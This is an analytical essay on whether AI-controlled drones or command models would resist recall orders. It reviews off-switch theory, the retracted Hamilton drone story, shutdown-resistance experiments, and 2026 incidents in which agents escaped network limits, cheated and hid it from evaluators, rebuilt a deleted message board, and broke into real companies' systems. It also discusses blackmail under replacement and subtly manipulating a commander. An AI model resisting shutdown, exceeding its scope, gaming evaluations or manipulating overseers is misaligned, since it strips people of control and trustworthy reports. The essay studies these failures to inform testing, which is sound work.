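Extra operators are useful only if the drones stop when an operator orders them to. Some researchers argue that a capable enough machine would have a reason not to stop, whoever gave the order. If they are right, a government could lose control of its drones without any jamming, theft or fault, even if a well-trained officer watched every target.

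### Five premises

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives one of the most explicit recent versions of the argument. A person who can override a machine might stop it from achieving its goal, so making an override less likely helps with almost any goal, whether fetching coffee or destroying a bridge. Suppose completing a task is worth 100 to a machine, and there is a 10% chance that somebody stops it first. The task is then worth 90 on average, and any easy way of making an override less likely would raise that figure.

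Clark traces the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot has to be running to do its job, so it would have a reason to resist being turned off even if it had no fear of death.

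These writers were discussing AI agents in general. Applied to an armed drone, or to the software that commands it, the argument has five premises:

1. The machine can plan and act without people.
2. It pursues an objective that its training shaped imperfectly.
3. Obeying an order to stop would hinder that objective.
4. The machine can tell that this is so, and can act on it.
5. Legal authority alone gives the machine no reason to obey.

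If all five are true, the machine has a reason to resist an order to stop from any government.

Drones such as Russia's V2U can already fly and choose targets without people. To refuse to defer to a government, a drone would also need to plan, pursue an objective as circumstances change and recognise an order as an obstacle, all of which require general intelligence. A better camera and a longer range would make a drone more dangerous, but no more likely to disobey.

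Researchers call this imperfect objective misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A misaligned system pursues something its makers did not intend, even though they meant well. For example, an army might want to halt an advance, but engineers might reward its software for each vehicle destroyed because vehicles are easy to count. The software would then have a reason to keep attacking after the enemy had turned back. An objective that captured everything the government wanted would also account for a ceasefire, so a recall would not conflict with it.

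Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how many objectives an order to stop would hinder. Clark reports that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most objectives make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which often means not being shut down. The proof concerns ideal decision-makers rather than trained software. The philosopher Gallow found a weaker pattern. He argued that if someone picked a machine's desires at random, we should put the odds that it would choose to promote its own survival at no better than even.

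Clark replies that the argument doesn't depend on random desires, since shutting down early makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. That seems right for a drone on its way to a bridge. But it shows only that the machine has some reason to resist, and Clark concedes that this doesn't predict that it will. If an army would shoot down a disobedient drone and ground all the others, software with the goal of destroying many bridges might destroy more by turning back when ordered.

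The premise that legal authority gives a drone no reason to obey is true, but it matters only if the drone also has a reason to resist. Soldiers obey governments out of duty, habit and loyalty to one another, and because they can go to prison if they refuse. None of this affects software unless engineers build in something equivalent. But a machine can respond to commands without such motives, as a lift does when it stops after someone presses the button.

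The conclusion that such drones would obey no government can also mislead, because a drone with a reason to resist a recall might still carry out every order to attack. Its owners might then discover the problem only when they wanted to stop fighting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would do better not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot is considering an action that would affect a human. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

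Suppose the action is a strike on a vehicle. There is a 0.6 probability that the vehicle is a tank, in which case the strike is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that it is a bus, in which case the strike is worth −20. Striking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who can tell tanks from buses, she will allow a strike on a tank and block one on a bus. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by deferring to her.

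But people make mistakes, so the last column of the table shows the value of waiting if she blocks every bad strike but also vetoes one in five good strikes.

| Robot's confidence that the strike is good | Strike at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who wrongly vetoes one good strike in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
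| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The robot should wait for the fallible human until it is about 91% confident that the strike is good. Beyond that point, her mistaken vetoes lose more value than she saves by preventing bad strikes. If the robot is certain that the strike is worth +10, waiting is worth 8 and striking is worth 10, so it has a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is the best choice for a robot that is certain of an action's value only if the human is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

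The problem with a weapon is that its software may be certain and wrong. Suppose headquarters recalls a drone because of a ceasefire, but the drone's software has no information about the ceasefire. If the software is certain that the strike is worth +10, it will treat the recall as a human mistake. If it has some doubt about its objective, it could treat the recall as evidence that the strike is no longer a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

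The result that a robot will defer to a human assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good, that the human knows whether the action is good, that asking her has no downside, and that they interact only once. Real operations would violate most of these assumptions. In combat, for example, waiting usually has a downside. If 30% of targets escape while the robot waits, then once it is about 87% confident that the action is good, it will act without asking, even if the human never makes mistakes.

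Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examined what happens when the human doesn't know everything the robot knows. In their example, an AI assistant helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

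If the assistant always asks before running code, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average over both versions is then 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore does not ask the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goals as she does.

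A drone and its commander may be in a similar position, because the software has a close view of the target while the commander knows about the ceasefire. Telling the commander more could make the drone defer less often. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, had that effect.

Other critics question whether engineers could build the right kind of doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors in the programmed objective, which the doubt is supposed to protect people against, can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown order. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) added that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain to learn it correctly. The incentive to defer also shrinks to nothing as the machine becomes certain of what people want, so a machine that learns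 from every veto might defer less as it gains experience.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers have disputed whether ignoring a shutdown order that a machine judges mistaken is a feature or a bug. It may be a feature in the toddler's car. In a weapon it looks much more like a bug, because a government that can stop its drones only when their software rates the order as correct has lost the power to decide. Governments sometimes call off attacks for reasons that no targeting software could evaluate, and sometimes for bad reasons, but they still have the right to make that decision.

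### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had apparently disobeyed in this way. According to the society's original summary of the talk, preserved in Willison (2023), the drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each attack. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was preferable, so when the human said no, it attacked the human.

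According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that the trainers then taught the drone not to kill its operator, and that it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The story spread widely before Hamilton corrected it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reported that on 2 June the society added a notice saying he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, according to Vice's *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, but added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Asia Times still presented the story as a simulation in which a weapon had turned against its operator.

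The story therefore provides no evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but it does illustrate how a badly chosen reward could favor preventing an operator's veto. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator forbids two of the attacks. The drone scores 80 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and then destroys every site. If the trainers add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower that transmits the operator's orders and then attacking every site.

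But the story works only if the drone can attack without an instruction from the operator. If each attack needed the operator's permission, the drone could not earn points after destroying the tower. Designers can therefore remove this incentive by requiring permission. A more capable machine might still try to obtain false permissions, so the system that issues permissions would need protection from the drone's software as well as from the enemy.

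The story also leaves out how the drone would have learned to attack its operator. A simple learning program finds such tricks by trial and error, so the simulation would have to include an operator or tower that the drone could destroy, and keep awarding points afterwards. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that programs using Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, behave as if they will always act optimally in future. In effect, they disregard the possibility that people will change their software. Such a program might learn to destroy a simulated tower because that raised its score, without being able to anticipate its trainers' response. As Stratton and Kehrt point out, Hamilton's correction did not rule out such a drone, but whether one is likely depends on the reward, the training and the software.

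### Objections and replies

The software in today's small drones has no concept of an order to stop, so the argument's premise that the machine can recognise such an order as an obstacle is false for these drones. Even a program that plans well may lack this concept. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on building AI agents that people can reliably shut down, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero can plan many moves ahead, but it almost certainly doesn't know that people could switch it off, and it can't prevent them. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

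The objection convincingly shows that disobedience is a poor explanation for anything a V2U or an AI-equipped Molniya has done. But it does not cover a system that combines a classifier with a planning model containing information about how recalls, jammers and command posts work. The training data of a model trained on a large share of the internet includes a great deal about all three.

Another obstacle is that small onboard computers can't run the largest planning models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a typical setup in which a small vision model on a cheap computer makes the split-second judgments and everything else runs in remote data centres. A drone that relies on a remote planning model loses access to it when the enemy jams the link.

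For now, this keeps the most capable models out of small drones, although computing hardware is improving and larger aircraft can carry more of it. But headquarters could still use one of those models to plan an attack and assign the drones' tasks before launch.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) doubt that any physical weapon could do catastrophic damage on its own, because it would run out of fuel and ammunition. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, and add that people can fit physical controls even to strategic weapons. They worry more about AI agents that attack computer networks, because these agents can copy themselves and need no ammunition.

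The dependence on supplies is probably the best reason to expect a state to survive a disobedient drone, but it is less reassuring if the command system disobeys. If one model directs 500 drones, a single failure could cause 500 attacks before any drone needs a new battery. The model would also run on networked computers, where the physical limits that Dubber and Lazar describe don't apply. It still couldn't load warheads, but if it also managed supplies, the people loading them might be relying on its information about the drones' purpose.

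Bogosian, a former artilleryman, argues that banning autonomous weapons would do little to protect people from a very advanced AI, which would not need an army's drones because it could hack, manipulate people, develop biological weapons or build its own robots. This is hard to dispute for an AI with all those abilities, but weapons would allow a less intelligent system to do serious harm too. A model that could never raise an army might still ignore a recall if an army had already given it 500 armed drones to direct.

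Bogosian also expects a machine with human-like general reasoning to be as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a human soldier. This scepticism would protect civilians if an intruder told the machine to attack them, but it could also lead the machine to reject lawful orders. One of his readers objected that several narrow programs might together do the work of a headquarters without any of them having general intelligence or anything like a conscience.

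Perhaps the most practical objection is that engineers can design machines to obey. Omohundro himself said that machines would tend to resist unless designers counteracted the tendency. One approach adjusts the machine's reward so that it is indifferent between continuing and shutting down. Another, which Clark attributes to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, designs the machine not to rank every outcome against every other. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such a machine.

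Carey suggests relying on less than a fully correct objective, such as one small module that people can verify. For a drone, this might be a separate circuit that receives the recall and cuts power to the motor or the fuse without going through the planning software. It would work whatever the software's objective was, as long as the software could not alter the circuit or block its signal. The software might still learn to avoid situations in which the circuit operates, for example by routing the drone through places with poor reception. But this would be much harder than ignoring a message, and engineers could test the circuit far more thoroughly than they could a large model.

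### A model that directs many drones

The argument could come to apply if command software used a general-purpose model. A commander could tell the model to search the northern valley and hold fire near the village, and the model would turn this into instructions for each drone.

The Pentagon is trying to build something close to this. In January 2026 it announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, launched it with Special Operations Command's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, the challenge is meant to produce prototypes that can command swarms able to make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention.

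The challenge was due to last six months and move from software development to live tests. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI were taking part. It also said that swarming was still largely unproven in combat, because drones must share information and adapt to losses while the enemy jams them. It is unclear who won or whether any entry worked well enough to use.

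At least two of the successful submissions included OpenAI's technology. One came from the defence contractor Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI, whose software would control the drones. Two people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targets. A spokesperson for OpenAI called its involvement cursory and said the partners had chosen to use its open-source model.

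Most of the argument doesn't apply to a model that only translates orders, because it has no mission to protect. But a diagram in the submission placed OpenAI's software in a section called "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machine. If every spoken order passes through the model, so does the order to stop. Even without authority over targets, the model could prevent a recall by mishearing "abort" or applying it to the wrong group of drones. That would be a malfunction, but if an army later expanded the model's role, the model would already be between the commander and the swarm. The army could avoid this dependence by giving the commander a stop button that bypasses the model.

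Suppose the army then asks the model to plan as well as translate. It gives the model an objective, such as preventing enemy vehicles from crossing a river for the next six hours, and lets it reassign drones as vehicles appear and drones are lost. The model now has a lasting objective, information about the battle that includes the commander's messages, and general knowledge from its training of how people stop machines. Most of the premises therefore hold, even if every drone carries only a classifier. It remains uncertain whether the model would defend the objective against its own commander.

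A planning model could weaken a commander's control without openly refusing an order. Clark argues that even a machine with a correctly specified concern for human welfare could have a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, because it can do so without hurting anyone. A model that scored better when the commander approved its plans might learn to describe doubtful targets confidently, or to put them near the end of a long list. The commander could still say no but would rarely see a reason to, so the control would be nominal.

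This conclusion applies only to a machine that treats its objective as settled and assigns no value to correction. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common such machines are, so finding out will take experiments rather than more argument.

### Whether "cloud-only" keeps a model out of weapons

In 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, hours after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate its rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the military unrestricted access to its models. According to Transformer, OpenAI said that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, and that it would enforce this by keeping its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as the computers inside drones.

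The reasoning is that a weapon has to make decisions in real time even when the enemy has cut its communications link, so the model that makes them has to run on board rather than in a data centre.

This is a reasonable argument about the last seconds of an attack, but it doesn't cover earlier decisions. According to reporting by The Atlantic that Transformer cites, Anthropic rejected the distinction because mesh networks can connect drones on the battlefield to data centres. The Atlantic's Ross Anderson described the boundary as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Armies want to keep drones as connected as they can, since a better link gives the drones access to a more capable model.

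"Cloud-only" also can't apply to an open-source model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI's partners had put this kind of model in their swarm submissions. An army could install it on a server at a command post or in a large enough aircraft, and OpenAI would have no technical way to switch it off.

OpenAI also said that it would run classifiers, programs that check how customers use its models, to help keep people involved where law or policy requires it. The Verge quoted a source who doubted that a classifier could confirm whether a person had really reviewed an attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

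One advantage of keeping a model in a data centre is that people can cut its power without having to reach a drone in flight. This would stop the planning but not necessarily the attacks, since drones built to keep operating without a link would carry out the last plan they received.

Anthropic's stated objection to putting its models in fully autonomous weapons would apply even if the models always obeyed orders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons could be critical to national defence but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A model that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier could do as much damage as one that ignores a recall order, and in a weapon built soon, such a mistake is more likely than disobedience.

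## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems disobeying

Almost all the evidence that a capable AI system might disobey an order comes from general-purpose models working on computers, not from weapons. In experiments, some of these models have kept working after being told to stop, though rarely when the order was clear and they could check who had sent it. In 2026, AI agents also went beyond their permitted tasks and broke into real companies' systems.

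### The October 2026 assessment

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of AI models. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They considered only systems that resist oversight without anyone intending it, which excludes theft by an enemy and people's gradual dependence on machines. Their definition also leaves out whether a system follows direct orders, such as a recall. They address this only under self-preservation, which they describe as resisting shutdown.

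Self-preservation is one of eight properties that theorists think an uncontrollable system would need. Others include strategic deception and situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. For each study, three of the authors separately judged whether the test measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They called a study "speculative" if it failed on any of these points. If most of a study's scores indicated a need for caution, they rated the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings. They rated a property highly plausible or highly implausible only if a study had mostly good scores.

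Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They gave the same grade to six of the eight properties, including self-preservation and deception. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible, and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers speculative because two studies disagreed.

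The grade for self-preservation is based on only two studies, and stricter scoring would lower it to "speculative". Both studies put models in artificial crises. In one, which tested 16 models, a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve or a role to play.

The grade for situational awareness matters to the argument that drones would disobey, because a machine can't resist an order for hindering its objective unless it recognises that the order would do so. But the assessment covers only models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues warn that newer models may differ, and that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

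### Palisade's shutdown test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes the task, in which a model on an isolated computer requests arithmetic problems one at a time and has to submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, the model receives a warning that its next request will shut the computer down. It can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on.

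In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini was told to allow a shutdown even if it had not finished its task. It still interfered with the shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. When a participant in a one-week BlueDot research project repeated the test, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team varied what it told Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

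| What the team told the model in advance | Runs in which it went straight to the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The team counted any other action as a failure, even looking at a file, so the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. The clearer wording also stopped all resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs, and in BlueDot's 100 runs with o4-mini. By the usual 95% bound, 1,000 runs without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3%, and 100 such runs suggest one below about 3%.

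Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and found it worked less well than the team's own. This would worry a commander whatever the cause, because two sets of instructions that both seem clear to a person can produce different rates of obedience.

### Survival, task completion or ambiguity

The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance. People had told Gemini to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so, without saying which mattered more. The model's written reasoning often suggested that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. When Gemini failed to comply, this idea appeared in 33% of runs without an advance warning and 89% of runs with one.

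The team then asked the models to shut down after they had submitted their answers, and all complied. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to resist at that point. The team accepts that the models may have a mild preference for continuing, but thinks the test is too sensitive to wording to detect it.

Critics commenting on the team's post objected that the original instructions were not very ambiguous. They also argued that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its task, and that the clearer instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning. One critic expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A defender of the study replied that a goal written in the instructions is much easier to override than one a model carries across situations.

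An unfinished task cannot fully explain the behaviour Anthropic found in tests set in a fictional company. Most of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without an explicit goal and after reading that their successor would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model can prefer to keep running in a test without being motivated by survival. The motive is even less clear in research that Jeremy Kahn (2026) described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, where models tried to prevent the shutdown of other models.

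For a weapon, evidence about task completion matters more than evidence about survival. A drive to complete its task would give a drone a reason to ignore a recall. If the drone explodes on its target, success destroys it, so a drive to survive would instead give it a reason to turn back. Even the explanation based on ambiguous instructions is only partly reassuring, because armies often give conflicting orders, such as to stop an enemy advance at all costs and to break off if told to.

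### Tests with orders the model could verify

A model may also keep working because it suspects that the order to stop is fake. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop at a random point in recordings of programming work and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which would show whether the order came from the trusted operator.

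The researchers tested seven recent models on 150 recordings. They inserted the order to stop, in six versions, at ten different points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. Two-thirds of the recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The rest, called SWE-chat, came from real developers' sessions. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests.

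These rates amount to about 1,200 failures. In roughly 300 of them, or 0.5% of all tests, the model had already confirmed that the order was genuine. These cases come closest to disobedience. In one, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

Some of the failures were less serious. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Other models treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to work faster, even though it ended with an order to stop. In more than half of the SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason.

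An earlier round without signatures shows how much the signature check helped. The researchers also hid fake stop orders in files that the models read while working, and the right response was to ignore them and continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake order, no check available |
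|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on who sent an order, Gemini was easy to stop, but an intruder could usually stop it too. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake orders, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. Much of the apparent disobedience in the third column may therefore be caution about orders the models couldn't verify. A drone's recall channel also has to distinguish real orders from fake ones, and authentication is the remedy in both cases.

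Four of the models stopped every time in the SWE-chat tests, which numbered 3,000 per model but came from only 50 sessions. If the tests were independent, the true rate of failing to stop would be below about 0.1%. But if whether a model stops depends mostly on the session, the tests are closer to 50 trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

The tests also began when the shutdown order arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never giving one would have scored perfectly. A planning model that made doubtful targets look convincing to its commander would also pass.

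### Models that control robots and drones

Palisade extended its experiment to a physical robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, and a person could press a large red button to shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes interfered with the shutdown, for example by changing the code that handled it. It interfered in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the two rates differ, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

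Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in the simulation but did not eliminate it. The model could interfere only because it had access to the shutdown code, and it would have had no code to change if the button had cut the power directly.

A robot can also continue a forbidden task without reasoning about its orders. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements of a simulated robot arm. The models had been trained, by several methods, not to perform a particular task, such as turning on a stove. Some left the stove alone when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on nearly every time when they took over after another model had begun the task.

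Other models stopped the task but dropped the bottle the arm was holding. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model to hold still at any stage of the forbidden task. This cut the completion rate after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops. A drone has no equally simple safe action, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't hold still and one that cuts its motor will fall on whatever is below. Its designers would have to train and test a safe response for each stage of the flight.

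AI models that behave well in text may not do so when they control a physical machine. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models harmful instructions. The models refused 73% of them in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none when controlling a real robot. It also had one of the best records in the shutdown tests, but those took place entirely on computers, so the results may be a poor guide to how it would behave in charge of a drone.

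The models in that study erred by obeying too much. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same tendency in models that plan a robot's actions. The best model declined only 39% of 6,069 instructions in a test of whether models decline to act when they should, such as when an instruction is ambiguous or impossible. A commander would probably encounter excessive obedience more often than refusal, since a weapon that obeys perfectly will carry out a mistaken order to attack.

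General-purpose models are also getting better at flying. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on using a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. In its best run, the top model, Fable 5, matched or beat a reference solution that people had built with AI help on four of the five parts of the task. It failed at mapping the office, and in a demonstration it flew the real drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The project measured the models' skill and did not test whether they obeyed. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* is slightly more relevant to whether a drone will stop, because it found that small open models navigated well but were poor at following the required procedure and ending the task.

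### The incidents of 2026

The agents in the 2026 incidents were doing work their developers had assigned. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built another.

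After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If the models mistook those organisations for part of the exercise, their error was like that of a drone that attacks outside its assigned area because its estimated position is wrong.

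That explanation fits the OpenAI case less well, because agents that try to hide their cheating have at least some information about what an evaluator would object to. Their attempts to hide it are also a reason not to treat the 2025 finding on situational awareness as current.

A developer whose model goes beyond its permitted task in a test can still decide not to release it. A government that found the same fault in a weapon it was considering could likewise decide not to buy it. The government would have much less choice if it found the fault during a war, with the weapon already in service.

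### Exceeding scope and rejecting authority

An agent exceeds its scope when it uses unauthorised means or attacks unauthorised targets, usually to finish an authorised task. It rejects authority when it carries on after receiving an order to stop that it recognises as genuine. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, treats these as separate faults. *Who Can Say No?* reports that one rule forbids a model from resisting correction or shutdown, and another forbids it from expanding its scope without permission.

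The incidents are mainly evidence of the first fault. Anthropic's rules said that its models must never resist being shut down, but the models could have broken into those organisations without violating that rule. The agents came closer to resisting correction when they rebuilt the message board, but they may have done so only because it was useful for their task. The best evidence of the second fault is the 0.5% of ShutdownMod tests in which a model verified the order and still didn't stop.

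A drone that always obeyed a recall could still do great harm by attacking outside its authorised limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on hacking, so their developers had authorised the kind of action but not the target. Armies also authorise a drone to attack, and only the limits on where and what it may attack separate a lawful strike from an unlawful one. If a planning model were rewarded for stopping vehicles and found that most of them crossed a bridge just outside its permitted area, it would have the same incentive to exceed its limits as those agents had. The commander could call off the attack only after noticing it.

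### How far the evidence applies to weapons

The agents in these tests and incidents are much more like a model that might one day direct many drones from a command post than like the software in today's small drones, which they barely resemble.

| Feature | AI agents in the tests and incidents | Drone with an image classifier | General-purpose model directing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Many steps, revised along the way | A route and rules that people set before launch | Many steps, revised as the battle changes |
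| Memory | The task so far, and sometimes shared files | Stored maps, a target list and the object it is tracking | Orders, reports and the positions of drones |
| Access to other systems | Other programs, and sometimes the internet | Its own motor, camera and fuse | The drones, their communications and perhaps their supplies |
| Training by reward | Usually, for completing tasks | Usually none, since it learns from labelled pictures | Probably, if a company adapts an existing model |
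| Form of a stop order | Text that the model interprets | A signal that a fixed program carries out | Text, unless a separate circuit bypasses the model |

The classifier and the agents can both behave differently in conditions their developers did not test. But a classifier can't decide that a recall is suspicious or that its task is nearly finished, so the shutdown experiments are no reason to expect a V2U or an AI-equipped Molniya to disobey.

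A drone with enough computing power to run a vision-language-action model would fall in between. It would turn an instruction directly into movements without necessarily planning far ahead. The failure to expect is the one Liu and colleagues found, in which the machine continues an action because its training did not cover stopping halfway.

The experiments apply best to a model at a command post, since a company would probably build it from the same kind of general-purpose model used in the tests. Even then, the rates of resistance would not apply directly. The army could sign orders to stop and give them explicit priority, which greatly reduced resistance in the tests. But a military mission may last for hours and involve an enemy who forges orders, so the model would have more grounds for treating a real order as fake.

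A low rate of disobedience would also have different consequences in a command model than in separate drones, because the failures would happen all at once, as with identical recognition software. If a recall failed 1% of the time, about five of 500 drones with independent models would typically keep flying, while a single model directing all 500 would fail to recall any of them about once in 100 attempts. A government trying to keep a ceasefire might explain away five stray attacks much more easily than 500.

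Chin and colleagues argue that a model can also cause a loss of control through disruption, without taking control itself. For example, a model that delayed a recall by ten minutes to finish its work could wreck a ceasefire, even if it was not trying to gain power.

### What a relevant test would measure

A useful test would use the whole weapon, including the planning model, the communications and the drones, because a model that behaves well in text may behave differently when it controls a machine. Testers would send genuine recall orders at different stages of a mission and count how many drones broke off before a simulated strike, how long they took and whether they reached a safe state. They would also send forged recall orders, because an enemy could easily defeat a weapon that obeyed them.

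Some test runs would have to distinguish between the possible causes of resistance. If the weapon ignored a recall during its mission but obeyed one afterwards, it would be acting to complete its task. If it stopped resisting once its priorities were stated more plainly, the original orders were probably ambiguous. Testers could place a valuable target just outside the permitted area to see whether the weapon stays within it. They could also test for subtler resistance by letting the model control which information reaches the commander and checking whether it leaves out facts that might lead to a recall.

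As with target recognition, ruling out rare failures would take tens of thousands of varied trials, and these would have to be repeated after any update that might change the model's behaviour. Most trials would have to be simulated. The robot dog experiment suggests that the simulations should be checked against real flights, since its ten physical trials could not show whether its own simulation was accurate.

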